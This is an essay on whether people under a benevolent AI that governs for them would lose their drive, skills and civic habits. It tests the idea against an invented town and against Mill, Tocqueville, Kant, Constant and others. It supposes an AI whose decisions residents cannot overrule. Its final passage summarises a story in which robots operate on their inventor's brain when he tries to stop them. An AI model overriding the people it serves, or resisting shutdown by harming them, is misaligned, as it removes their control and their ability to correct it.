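# Would people stay motivated and able to govern themselves if a benevolent AI ran things for them?

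## The question and the claims it contains

Benevolent paternalism is rule by an agent that decides for people, for their own good, without needing their agreement. The alternative is self-government, in which people make, contest and revise the decisions that bind them, individually or together. In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill imagined a good despot who manages everything for his subjects, and political theorists still argue about whether people could live under such a ruler and remain able to govern themselves. For most of that time the despot was a thought experiment because no human ruler could know enough to run everybody's affairs well, but an advanced AI might.

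Designers of AI systems already face a smaller version of this question. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI meant to promote human flourishing, asks when a system may resist what a user says they want in order to serve that user's longer-term good. It also asks whether the person, the community, the company or a democratic body has the right to say what that good is.

Unease about rule by a benevolent AI is partly moral and partly based on a factual claim, called the erosion claim here, that people's capacity for self-government decays when they lose real responsibility. A person has real responsibility when they have to make a decision, the outcome depends on them, and they bear the consequences.

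### A town with nothing left to decide

Ostrey is an invented town of 20,000 people. It used to have an elected council, a school board, juries and a volunteer fire crew, and its households paid their own bills and looked after their own boilers. Now an AI does all of this. It sets the budget each spring and chooses whether to fund the ring road or the swimming pool. When two neighbours quarrel over a drain, it makes a ruling that both usually find fair. It runs the water, the buses, the clinic and the schools. At home it orders food, replaces boilers before they fail and arranges care for ageing parents. Everyone has a comfortable income.

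In the scenario, the AI's decisions turn out at least as well as those of the best human officials, and it aims only at the residents' good. It guarantees comfort and order, so nobody in Ostrey goes hungry through its mistakes or their own. It hears complaints and explains its decisions, but residents cannot overrule it. It forbids very little. People may paint, play football and argue about the budget in the pub. They may also look after their own children, though the children will be fine even if they don't.

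The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* gives three conditions for paternalism: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the agent acts without that person's consent, and the agent does so only because it believes the person will be better off. The budget fits these conditions well enough, but the boiler doesn't clearly fit, because a resident who wakes to a warm house may feel that nobody has interfered with anything. Ostrey's people would gladly hand over much of what they lose, as a convenience. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, similarly describes the loss of human capability as the sum of many small decisions to delegate, each rational for the person who makes it.

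Groups complicate the matter further, and Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, remarks that the conceptual debate has largely ignored these complications. The same budget applies to the resident who asked for the AI and the neighbour who campaigned against it, so it may be a service to one and an imposition on the other. The erosion claim doesn't depend on whether residents agreed to the AI, because a town that voted for it unanimously would get just as little practice at governing.

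### Political and practical responsibility

Ostrey's residents have lost both political and practical responsibility, but they could have lost one without the other. Political responsibility covers voting, jury service, local office and other ways of settling common affairs. Practical responsibility covers earning a living, planning ahead, repairing things and caring for others. A peasant under an absolute monarch had a great deal of practical responsibility and almost no political responsibility. A rich heir with a large staff may chair the council without ever having paid a bill in person. An AI could take over government and leave people their jobs, or run every household and leave government to the residents.

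Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* addresses the practical side. It argues that if a vehicle takes us wherever we wish and an AI writes whatever we ask for, we go on choosing ends but never means. This fairly describes Ostrey's kitchens, but it understates the change at the town hall, where the AI now decides between the road and the pool, which is a choice of ends.

The word "autonomy" blurs the distinction because people apply it to both towns and persons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, the term first came into prominence in ancient Greece as a description of self-governing city-states. In this report it means a person's ability to form their own aims and act on them. That differs from being left alone, since someone in Ostrey could go undisturbed all day and still have no aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy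 in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) similarly distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are really that person's own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, breaks autonomy into parts. Authenticity is having values and motives of one's own. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence supports both and consists of understanding, planning and self-regulation. Ostrey's AI narrows agency by design, since it takes away opportunities to carry out one's choices. The erosion claim is about what then happens to people's values, motives and competence.

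People's ability to govern themselves may vary from one area of life to another. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) work with domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a defined realm of skill. The encyclopedia entry on autonomy gives the example of an addicted smoker, who may be autonomous in general but helpless about cigarettes. If autonomy is local in this way, a resident who can no longer plan a week's meals might still be a good juror. Most of the available evidence concerns only one sort of responsibility, so any inference from household life to civic life, or the reverse, needs its own support.

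### Four claims inside the erosion claim

Writers on AI tend to treat several claims as one. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" is one of 24 risks that Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put to a panel of 272 experts. Its definition includes a feeling (disempowerment), a circumstance (losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life) and a loss of ability (cognitive enfeeblement). *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes enfeeblement in more detail, as the loss of human knowledge, skill and initiative through dependence on machines. In its account, delegation weakens individuals, automation inside organisations turns that weakness into helplessness across society, and past some threshold the process becomes self-reinforcing. Any of these steps could fail to happen even if the others did. It is better to divide the erosion claim into its parts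 and ask what would count for and against each.

**Drive.** The claim is that people who no longer have to act stop wanting to, so they start fewer things and give up sooner. An empty public gallery at Ostrey's town hall would not show this, because staying at home is sensible when attendance changes nothing. A better test is how hard people try when their effort matters again. Suppose the AI gives one neighbourhood a sum of money and leaves the residents to make something of it. If they try less hard than similar people from a town without an AI, that is evidence for the claim, while equal effort is evidence against it. It would also be evidence against the claim if they had spent their years under the AI absorbed in gardens, choirs and amateur astronomy, because they would have moved their drive elsewhere.

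**Skill.** People who stay motivated may still lose skills they need to govern themselves, such as reading a set of accounts. The test is to switch the AI off for a while and compare how well people do its tasks with their own earlier performance and with that of people who kept practising. A clear decline would support the claim, no decline would count against it, and a decline that a week's refresher reverses would support only a weak version. Children born after the handover need a separate comparison because they will not have learned these skills to begin with.

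People can also lose their drive while keeping their skills. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that people may lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation. It argues that a deeper danger than this loss of knowledge is damage to the capacities by which people find what matters to them, commit to it and coordinate around it. On that account, Ostrey could still have its manuals and plenty of people able to follow them, but nobody who cared to do so.

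**Civic habits and institutions.** A town needs more than capable individuals to govern itself. Some of its people must know how to chair a meeting, whom to trust with the money and when to accept a lost vote. It also needs civic virtue, the disposition to give time and effort to common affairs and to follow shared rules without being forced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes this more briefly as a willingness to do one's part for the public good. The claim is that these habits weaken when people have nothing to decide, as do the parties, committees and local newspapers that sustain them. It gains support if a place long run from above gets its own council and then has fewer candidates for unpaid posts and more people ignoring unenforced rules than a comparable place. It loses support if the football club and the churches supply the new council with treasurers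 and chairs within a year or two.

**Permanence.** This is the claim that nobody can undo the losses, and it needs the strongest evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence, and they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. The claim would gain support if a people got responsibility back, with time and help, and still could not use it a generation later. A single good recovery would show that the loss is not always permanent, though it could still be permanent in some cases.

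The handover could also be permanent if Ostrey's residents were as able as ever to govern themselves but had no lawful or physical way to take the town back. The terms of the handover would then explain the permanence, rather than any loss of ability.

The claim that a loss would be permanent assumes that there is a loss. Otherwise the claims can be true or false in any combination. The losses they describe may well reinforce one another, since people without drive do not practise and so forget their skills, and I suspect this is why the combined story sounds so plausible. But evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist about causal pathways in general.

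### Objections that need no erosion

Many philosophers would object to Ostrey even if it passed every one of these tests. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, separates two liberal arguments against paternalism. The practical one is that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or less good than refusing it would. The other is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whether or not its consequences are bad. Erosion, if it happens, is a harm, so it supports the practical argument, but the argument from rights does not depend on it. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, identifies freedom with non-domination, which means not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". By that standard, Ostrey's people became unfree when the AI took over, whatever happened to their abilities later.

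According to the encyclopedia entry on autonomy, the philosopher Joel Feinberg noted that "autonomy" can mean either the capacity to govern oneself or the actual condition of self-government. On the first morning under the AI, the people of Ostrey have lost the condition but still have all of the capacity. This distinction separates the moral objection, which is about the condition, from the erosion claim, which is a prediction about the capacity.

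So a finding that skills survive would not answer Pettit's objection. Meeting his objection would not protect the skills either, because a veto that residents held but never used might make them much freer and leave them just as out of practice. But the empirical and moral questions are not fully separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism points out that whether an intervention does more good than harm is only partly an empirical matter. If a person's good includes making their own decisions, taking those decisions away is already a harm. Data can show how far Ostrey's skills have fallen, but not how large a fall is worth accepting in return for comfort.

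The danger that the AI is not benevolent, or does not stay so, is a separate issue. Saeri and colleagues list AI that pursues its own goals against human ones as a different risk from loss of agency. The question assumes a good AI, without predicting that anyone can build it, to see whether any reason for alarm remains once the obvious one is removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers think people with weaker decision-making skills would be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors. If they are right, the erosion of those skills would make a bad AI more dangerous, which is a reason to care about the erosion but not evidence that it occurs.

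### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody has lived in Ostrey, so all the evidence comes from situations that resemble it in some respects and differ in others.

Arguments from political theory can show what follows from given assumptions and expose skipped steps, but they can't show whether people forget, or how fast. The randomised experiment is the best tool for establishing cause and effect. A researcher uses chance to decide who gets control over a decision, so a reliable difference between the groups comes from the control itself. But experiments on people are usually short, with small stakes, and the participants go home afterwards to lives full of responsibility.

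A natural experiment is a case where history or chance, rather than a researcher, sorted comparable people into different conditions, as when a new border splits a region. These cases can run for generations and involve real power, so they are the closest thing we have to a test of civic habits and of permanence. But few governments imposed from above have been both competent and kind, so people who lost self-rule often faced poverty or fear as well, and it is hard to tell which did the damage.

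Observing people who already rely on AI at work is realistic, but people choose how much to rely on it, and those who delegate most may have been the least interested in the task to begin with. Surveys record what people say they want. They are evidence about whether a town would vote for Ostrey's AI and about little else, because respondents are poor at predicting how living under it for twenty years would change them.

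All of this evidence is limited because, in nearly every real case, somebody nearby is still governing. A worker with no say in the office still has a household to run, and a people emerging from foreign rule can copy its neighbours or hire their officials. If every town were like Ostrey, there would be no one to copy, so past recoveries may make recovery look easier than it would be.

Measurement is also poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings between people and AI, little long-term research, and no empirical method for detecting erosion of autonomy across a whole society. It calls such effects highly speculative for now, and adds that it can be hard to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. A researcher can test one person's drive and skill in an afternoon, but evidence about civic habits and about whether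 changes are permanent has to come mostly from history.

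## Mill, Tocqueville and their critics on whether self-rule must be practised

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill called badly mistaken the common Victorian saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if the monarch were sure to be good. For the sake of argument, he allowed the despot good laws, honest courts, light taxes and the best people in every post. He noted that this was a large concession, because such a ruler would have to know in detail what every branch of government was doing in every district, with only the same twenty-four hours a day as any labourer. Even if somebody could manage it, the result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity" running the affairs of a mentally passive people, and Mill asked what sort of human beings could grow up under such an arrangement.

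Ostrey's AI is very nearly the ruler he imagined, without the problem of the twenty-four hours.

### Mill's argument in steps

Mill made his case in a few long paragraphs of prose. As a list of premises, it looks like this:

1. The despot is wise, well informed and well-meaning, and governs as well as anyone could. (Granted for the sake of argument.)
2. Under absolute power, the people have no effective say in their common affairs. (True by definition.)
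3. All but a few people make a serious effort to think only when they expect some practical result from it. (Empirical.)
4. So the people stop thinking seriously about public affairs, and what they still know of them is an amateur's knowledge. (Follows from 2 and 3.)
5. People care about what they act for, and someone with nothing to do for their country will stop caring about it. (Empirical.)
6. So their feelings shrink to the material interests and amusements of private life. (Follows from 2 and 5.)
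7. A people in this state declines within a few generations and loses the spirit to resist a bad ruler or a foreign conqueror. (Empirical.)
8. The merit of a government lies partly in what it makes of its citizens, and not only in how well it runs their affairs. (A judgement of value.)
9. So even a perfectly good despotism is a bad form of government, and in an advanced country it does more harm than a bad one. (The conclusion, which needs both the facts and the judgement of value.)

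Mill moves too quickly from a people's lack of power to their passivity. He writes that their passivity is "implied in the very idea of absolute power", but this is true only in the sense that train passengers are passive because they aren't driving. A passenger may still be able to drive a train. The claim that the people of Ostrey will become incurious and listless is a prediction, and it has to rest on the claims about thought and feeling.

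Mill's claim that people rarely think hard when their thinking can have no effect is plausible for dull subjects. Hardly anyone would work through Ostrey's drainage accounts if nobody could act on the findings. Mill adds that the certainty of having no effect deters people more than active discouragement does. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, since people solve chess problems, learn dead languages and argue for hours about a team selection they cannot change. Mill's fallback is that this kind of thinking stays shallow, like knowledge of the mechanical arts in someone who has never handled a tool. That claim is better and easier to test, since it predicts that the debaters in Ostrey's pub will talk fluently about the budget but be bad at drawing one up.

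He also lists what would survive under a despot. Families would still manage the common business of life, which calls for some practical intelligence. A few scholars would pursue science for pleasure. The state would still train officials and probably soldiers. Only the scholars remain in Ostrey, where the AI needs no officials and households have almost no business left to manage. If Mill is right about the mechanism, the losses should therefore go further there than under any human despot.

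Mill's position on feeling is less clear. "The food of feeling is action," he writes, and even affection within a family lives on kindnesses freely done. The parents of Ostrey are free to do those kindnesses, but they lack the knowledge that their children would suffer without them. Mill doesn't say whether affection needs that knowledge too. The answer matters a great deal, because a benevolent ruler can leave people any amount of optional activity but can't make that activity necessary without ceasing to protect them.

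Mill supports his claim about national decline with history. He contrasts the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, the Italian republics with the feudal monarchies, and Switzerland, Holland and England with Austria and pre-revolutionary France. In every pair the free state was richer and better governed. But these monarchies were not good despotisms, and Mill himself describes their plundering tax systems and secret courts. He comes closest to a real test with Rome, where he says nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus left people without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. Augustus came to power after decades of civil war, however, in which many of the men most likely to resist had died, so exhaustion explains the lack of rebellion about as well as mild rule does.

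The judgement of value is also weaker if an AI does the governing, because Mill's main reason for judging a government by what it makes of its citizens would no longer apply. That reason is practical. Government consists of human actions, so it can be no better than the people who carry them out. Without it, there is still the belief that an active, thoughtful life is better in itself than a comfortable passive one, and the wish to keep people capable in case the ruler fails. To persuade the contented, Mill argues that most apparent contentment is really discontent mixed with laziness, and that people who want things but make no effort to get them come to envy those who do, but this hardly applies in Ostrey, where everyone has a working boiler.

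Mill considers whether a despot might avoid this harm by holding final authority in reserve while allowing a free press, letting localities run their own affairs and consulting elected councils. He accepts that much of the harm would disappear, because people would get practice in public business. Sooner or later, though, a majority would oppose the ruler, who could either give way and be a despot only in name, or crush the opposition and be an ordinary despot. If he did neither, he would face a lasting quarrel with an organised public, which Mill is sure a king would lose. Mill didn't have to consider a ruler who could keep overruling the public indefinitely without repressing it.

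### Tocqueville's mild despotism

Mill worried most about the loss of great public questions, but Alexis de Tocqueville, a French politician who had toured the United States in the early 1830s, thought the loss of small decisions was more dangerous. The second volume of his *Democracy in America* (1840) ends with a warning about a new kind of oppression that would degrade people without tormenting them. He could find no name for it, since "despotism" and "tyranny" both seemed wrong to him.

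Tocqueville starts with the limits on earlier rulers. The Roman emperors had enormous power and often used it savagely, but only against a few people. They lacked the information and administrative machinery to manage everyone's life, and most provinces had their own administration. Modern states had fewer such limits. Meanwhile, social equality had dissolved the old ranks and ties, leaving similar people who each lived for family and friends and regarded everybody else as a stranger. None of them was strong enough to stand up to the state alone. Equality had also made manners gentler, so he expected their rulers to be guardians rather than tyrants.

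Tocqueville imagined an "immense and tutelary power" standing above the crowd, like a guardian over a ward. It provides for people's security, foresees their needs, helps them find pleasure, directs their industry and divides their inheritances. A parent does similar things to prepare a child for adulthood, but this power leaves people as children. Because it does so much, each person has fewer occasions to choose and less to gain from choosing well. A network of small, uniform rules then covers the whole society, and even energetic people can't find a way through it. The rules seldom force anyone to act, but they mostly stop people from starting things, until the nation becomes a flock of timid, industrious animals with the government as its shepherd.

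Tocqueville expected people under this regime to remain "industrious", busy with private gain, while they lost the will to act unprompted and the ability to act together. He was forecasting the decay of civic habits and the kind of drive that sustains them, so seeing people work hard would not have reassured him.

Tocqueville did not think elections would solve this problem. He argued that people want both to be free and to be led, and that they satisfy both wishes by electing their guardians. They give up their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it. He thought an elected guardian was far better than an unaccountable one, but he believed that daily obedience in small matters, which affects everyone, wore down the will in a way that obedience on a few great occasions did not. He expected people who had stopped managing their own affairs to choose badly when they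 voted.

Tocqueville and Mill would therefore disagree about Ostrey if the AI ran the kitchens, the boilers and the household accounts but left the council to the residents. By Mill's reasoning, the town would keep most of what matters, since its people would still have public questions to settle. By Tocqueville's, the town would be in serious trouble, which would soon be visible in the council.

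Tocqueville's account is hard to test because isolation and a taste for small pleasures come first and lead people to accept the guardian. An observer who found listless citizens under a generous state could not tell whether the state had made them listless or listless people had wanted such a state. Tocqueville also did not claim that the damage had to be permanent. He thought a government with an elected head and absolute control over everything else was too unstable to last, and that the people might then either create freer institutions or submit to a single master.

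### Schools of freedom

Tocqueville's remedy was practice in self-government. The first volume of his book (1835) describes the New England township, where residents met to settle local business and filled many small offices themselves. He compared town meetings to primary schools, because they bring liberty within ordinary people's reach and teach them how to use it. He valued juries for the same reason, especially in civil cases. He was not sure that juries did much good for the litigants, but he was certain that they did a great deal for the jurors, who learned some law, got used to judging a neighbour fairly and took responsibility for a result. He also thought voluntary associations taught people how to act together for a common purpose.

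Tocqueville's best example is a man who takes no interest in the affairs of the state, but who sees at once how public business affects his own when somebody proposes to run a road across the end of his land. Ostrey's ring road might make the people who live beside it see the same connection, but the AI chooses the route.

Tocqueville also wanted these bodies to resist the government. He proposed giving some administrative powers to groups of private citizens serving temporarily. He hoped that large associations would replace the old nobility as bodies too strong for a ruler to push aside, and he relied on a free press and independent courts to protect individuals who had no powerful friends. A choir in Ostrey may well teach its members to keep accounts and settle quarrels, but it is harder to see how it would teach them to resist the AI that governs them and heats their hall.

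Mill agreed about the value of minor public duties. He thought jury service and parish offices made lower-middle-class Englishmen far broader in their ideas than people who had only copied documents or served behind a counter. His explanation is good: someone doing public work has to weigh interests other than their own, apply rules that exist for the general good, and work beside people with more experience of both. But the comparison is weak evidence. English law at the time restricted jury service to men with a certain amount of property, so the jurors probably differed from the clerks before they served.

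### Kant on learning by stumbling

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant had a moral objection to kindly rule and, separately, a theory of how people learn to do without it. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he describes a government that treats its subjects as a father treats his children and calls it "the greatest conceivable despotism". People disagree about what happiness is, and in Kant's view nobody may force another person to be happy in a way that person has not chosen. This objection applies even if the father makes no mistakes. Subjects of a paternal government have no rights and can only hope that the ruler stays kind. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* explains that he did not consider the happiness of citizens a proper aim of the state. Kant would therefore reject Ostrey from its first day, before anyone had forgotten how to govern themselves, much as Pettit would on grounds of non-domination.

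In the same essay, Kant would give the vote only to adult men who were their own masters, meaning that they supported themselves by some property or skill and served nobody but the commonwealth. He used this condition to exclude servants and labourers as well as women, and few people would defend it now. But if depending on somebody else for a living disqualifies a voter, nobody in Ostrey qualifies, because the town lives on an income from its AI.

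Kant set out his theory of learning in a short essay of 1784, *What Is Enlightenment?* He wrote that it is comfortable to remain a minor, with a book to supply one's understanding, a pastor to act as one's conscience and a doctor to choose one's diet. Kindly guardians encourage this by keeping people in leading-strings, the reins once used to steady toddlers, and warning them that walking alone is dangerous. Eventually their wards become unable to think for themselves because they have never been allowed to try. Kant believed that this inability was real but that people could overcome it, as a child learns to walk after a few falls. He thought individuals seldom manage this alone, but a public free to argue in print is almost certain to do so eventually, because there are always a few independent thinkers, even among the guardians, who spread the habit to others.

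Kant is much more hopeful about recovery than Mill, and they also disagree about what thinking requires. Kant praised Frederick the Great of Prussia as a ruler strong enough to let his subjects argue as much as they liked, provided they obeyed. He suggested that a little less civic freedom could give the mind more room to develop. Ostrey's pub operates on almost the same terms. If Kant is right, its regulars could stay intellectually lively for generations without any power over the budget, whereas Mill's claim about thought implies that only a few of them could. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Kant expected free argument to change the government eventually. He doesn't describe what would happen to people who knew that it never would.

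Kant also answered those who said that some nation, or some landlord's bondmen, were not yet ripe for freedom. On that principle, he wrote, freedom would never arrive, because people become ripe for it only by using their powers freely. He expected their first attempts to be clumsy and usually to leave them worse off, and in more danger, than under someone else's care. He condemned the belief that people under guardianship are unfit for freedom by nature, which lets their guardians postpone it indefinitely, but he did not condemn rulers who delayed the change because circumstances forced them to.

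### The despot who educates

Mill worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858, and he exempted peoples he called barbarian from his argument. In *On Liberty*, he permits despotism over such peoples if it aims at their improvement and achieves it, but only until they can improve through free and equal discussion (Chiu and Taylor, *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, 2011). In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he says they have no rights as a nation except a right to treatment that will fit them to become one as early as possible.

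Chiu and Taylor piece together from Mill's writings the training he had in mind. A people without settled government first learns obedience and steady work under an absolute ruler. The ruler then replaces direct commands with general laws and leaves people to work out how to comply. Small farmers with secure tenure and fixed rents would suit the next stage. Because they keep whatever they produce beyond the rent, they plan, save and worry, and Mill thought this worry was excellent exercise for the mind. After that, people learn to resist local tyrants, with the distant monarch as their ally. They also learn to think about the interests of the whole country, partly by sending representatives to a council that can advise but not decide. By the end, the ruler has created the institutions of self-government and the citizens to run them, and can leave.

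Mill has a respectable defence against the charge that this contradicts his case against the good despot. He judges every government by how it shapes its people. By that standard, despotism may suit people who have yet to learn certain habits and harm people who already have them. He also limits his harshest verdict on the good despot to countries "at all advanced in civilisation". Chiu and Taylor defend the theory's coherence along these lines, although they doubt that any colonial power could carry it out.

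Mill's exception contradicts one of his stronger statements, that passivity and decline are "inherent necessities of despotic government". If a despot can train peasants to plan ahead and villagers to resist their landlords, absolute power alone does not make people passive. The harm must depend on how much the ruler does for them and whether they ever regain the power to decide.

So an educating despot is at least conceivable, and a benevolent AI would escape the objections that Chiu and Taylor press hardest, because it is assumed to have good motives and complete information. Chiu and Taylor ask why any despot would work towards his own removal. They find that Mill answers only that rivalry with other powers might push him into it or that the conscience of well-chosen officials might be enough. They also describe well-meaning officials who failed through ignorance. In Bengal, British administrators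 mistook hereditary rent collectors, the zemindars, for landowners on the English model and gave them the land, which left the peasants supporting landlords who did nothing to improve it.

Complete information creates a different difficulty, however. Mill says people learn under what he calls the government of leading-strings because the ruler can't regulate every detail of their work and lives, and so has to let them do much for themselves. Ostrey's AI can regulate every detail. To educate people in Mill's way, it would have to deliberately let them make mistakes that it could have prevented, and some of those mistakes would hurt someone.

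Mill's exception also does not justify the original handover. Ostrey's residents ran a council, sat on juries and put out their own fires, so by his test they needed no guardian. If their grandchildren have lost the ability to govern themselves, they do need one by his test, and the AI's rule will have produced the condition that justifies it. Kant saw this trap in claims that a people is not yet ripe for freedom. As a safeguard, Mill requires that the training for self-rule work, but he leaves the rulers to judge whether it has. India, for example, did not become independent until 1947, eighty-six years after *Considerations* appeared.

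Mill argued that any schooling that makes people more than machines eventually leads them to claim control of their own actions, and he cited the leaders of the French Enlightenment, who had been taught by Jesuits. If he is right, the pupils of Ostrey's excellent schools should eventually ask for control of their town. If several generations never ask, either the schools are not educating them in Mill's sense or he was wrong about what education does.

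The colonial passages further weaken Mill's historical evidence. His picture of peoples stuck for centuries under paternal rule comes largely from Egypt, China and "Orientals" in general, whom he calls the most envious of all mankind. He supports this only with the prejudices of his time. Without those examples, his evidence that good despotism leads to permanent decline consists of a few remarks about Greece and Rome.

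### Constant on the pleasures of private life

Mill assumes that people absorbed in private life have declined. Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-French politician and writer, had given reasons to doubt this in his 1819 lecture *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*. He argues that the free citizens of antiquity and those of modern Europe wanted different things. An ancient citizen voted on war and peace, judged officials and could help condemn a general to death, but he had hardly any freedom in private life. In Sparta, a musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. A modern citizen wants to choose a trade and a religion, use his property as he likes, and come and go without explaining himself.

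Constant traced the change to circumstances. In a small republic each man could see that his vote mattered, while in a large modern state his influence is too slight to notice. Slavery had given ancient citizens the leisure for politics. Commerce now fills people's days, supplies their wants without help from the authorities and gives them a taste for independence. Modern people who traded private freedom for a share of political power would therefore give up more than the ancients did and get less in return. He blamed much of the suffering of the French Revolution on men who had tried to force that trade on people who didn't want it. Levy (2019), in *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns*, likewise finds the ancient idea of liberty behind much of the Revolution's ideology.

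This is a serious challenge to Mill. People who ignore politics may put great energy into businesses, friendships, worship and love affairs. When Mill compares citizens without public duties to sheep nibbling grass side by side, he may only be expressing his own preference for politics. If the residents of Ostrey keep all these private pursuits, it's not obvious that their drive has weakened.

But Constant's reasons don't apply very well to Ostrey. He observes that 20,000 Athenians could never have spent their days debating if slaves had not been doing the work. Ostrey also has 20,000 residents, and an AI does the work for them. They therefore have the leisure that modern citizens lacked, in a town small enough for each of them to matter. Constant's point about the variety of private pleasures still applies. Those pleasures may be enough to keep people out of the town hall, but they no longer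 make politics a poor use of time.

Constant gives a further reply in the lecture itself, which ends by warning that modern people, busy with their own affairs, will give up their share of political power too easily. Rulers will gladly take the burden from them and offer to make them happy, and he tells his listeners to refuse. He says that a rich man may employ a steward to save himself trouble, but checks the accounts unless he is a fool. Constant also calls political liberty the most effective means of self-improvement, which is close to what Mill would say four decades later. But he never had to consider a steward who made no errors. He objects to governments doing people's private business for them because they do it worse and at greater expense than people would themselves.

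### Schumpeter, Brennan and Pateman on what participation teaches

The economist Joseph Schumpeter denied that the people govern even in a democracy. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) he defined democracy as a method of choosing governments, in which politicians compete for votes as firms compete for customers. Voters choose a government and can later dismiss it, but he thought they should leave it alone between elections, and he disapproved even of bombarding representatives with letters. He approved of this division of labour because he believed that ordinary citizens think less clearly when they turn to politics, and put less disciplined effort into a national question than into a game of bridge.

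If Schumpeter is right, most citizens of ordinary democracies already go without the practice in self-rule that Mill thought vital, and their democracies carry on anyway. Most people would then lose no such practice if an AI governed for them.

The best reply comes from Schumpeter's own diagnosis. He found voters sensible about their work, their families and often their town, where they feel the results of their decisions. In national politics, he thought, one person's opinion changes nothing, so people lose their sense of responsibility and stop taking care. The erosion claim relies on the same mechanism, which gives a reason to expect that residents with no responsibility at home or in the town would become as careless about both as Schumpeter's voters are about foreign policy. His modest version of democracy also requires, among other things, good politicians, a well-trained civil service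 and a public with enough self-control to accept laws it dislikes. After a generation without politicians or civil servants, Ostrey might struggle to run even this modest democracy.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan makes the harsher charge that taking part in politics often makes people reason worse. He sorts citizens into hobbits, who know and care little about politics, hooligans, who follow it as fans follow a team, and vulcans, who think about it calmly and with evidence. Mill hoped that participation would turn hobbits into something like vulcans, but Brennan argues that it mostly turns them into hooligans, who accept the facts that suit their side and come to despise their neighbours. He cites the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that Americans who often discuss politics with opponents tend to be less politically active. Voters also have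 little incentive to correct a comfortable error, because a single vote almost never decides an election.

Brennan treats Mill's educative claim as a hypothesis that its supporters have failed to confirm. Active citizens tend to know more, but perhaps only because well-informed people are keener to take part. He is open to replacing democracy with epistocracy, in which people who know more have more political power. This is similar to the guardianship that the political scientist Robert Dahl examined. Contrary to the usual fear about Ostrey, Brennan's argument suggests that with no elections to win, neighbours who once fell out over politics might become friendlier and think more clearly.

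Brennan is right that the burden of proof is on Mill's side. Mill's examples of Athens and English jurors would not persuade anyone who doubted him, and experiments on participation are needed to separate what people learn by taking part from what they already knew. But Brennan's evidence is mostly about voters, partisans and political discussion, and Mill and Tocqueville recommended a different kind of participation. Tocqueville thought an occasional election was too brief to keep people's faculties in use, and Mill wanted citizens to hold some public office at least now and then. A parish officer has real responsibility, because he has to settle particular cases with other people and then go on living in the parish. A voter in a national election has almost no responsibility of this kind. So voting may well make people more partisan while local office makes them more capable.

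Few citizens of a modern democracy ever hold a local office, and many never sit on a jury. If only duties of that kind educate people, as this reply implies, existing democracies do little to keep most of their citizens fit to govern. Replacing those democracies with an AI would then deprive those citizens of less practice than Mill's argument suggests.

The political theorist Carole Pateman had drawn a different lesson from the same shortage of practice. She argued in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) that people should get more of it, and get it at work, where they spend most of their time and live under somebody's authority. She took from Rousseau, Mill and the English socialist G. D. H. Cole the idea that people become fit to take part by taking part, so a participatory system produces the qualities it needs. She could therefore answer Schumpeter that citizens are apathetic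 because their institutions give them so little to do, and that their apathy doesn't prove they couldn't do more.

Pateman looked for evidence in studies of political efficacy, a person's belief that they can affect what happens in politics. In a survey of five countries, the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba had found more of it among people who had a say in decisions at home, at school and especially at work. Pateman also examined Yugoslavia, where elected workers' councils formally ran the factories. Many workers served on them, but managers and skilled men had the most influence in the discussions.

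Pateman counted participation as full only when everyone has equal power over the outcome. She called it partial when workers can influence a decision but management keeps the final power, and pseudo-participation when a manager invites discussion only to win acceptance for a decision he has already made. Ostrey's residents, who may complain and receive an explanation, have partial participation at best, and only when a complaint changes the AI's decision. Pateman accepted that even pseudo-participation can raise workers' confidence. This should worry anyone who measures efficacy, because people can evidently come to feel capable without having any power.

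Brennan would also object to this evidence because confident people may seek out jobs that give them a say, rather than gaining confidence from having one, and because confident people can still have poor judgement. Pateman's theory is more useful for understanding how unusual Ostrey is. A subject of Mill's good despot might still have learned something about self-government in a workshop or guild, by bargaining over wages, contesting rules and persuading colleagues. Ostrey's residents have lost both the workplace and the council, so if Pateman is right about where people learn, they will have to learn what they can from running the football club.

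## Arguments about life under a benevolent AI

Novelists described machines that look after everybody long before anyone could build one. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in separate rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them food, medicine, music and conversation at the press of a button. They spend their days giving one another lectures. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more, so people get used to the bad air when it starts to fail, and they die when it stops. The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) are more attentive. They are robots with orders to serve people and guard them from harm, and they take away anything that might hurt someone. When their inventor tries to stop them, they operate on his brain and he wakes up content.

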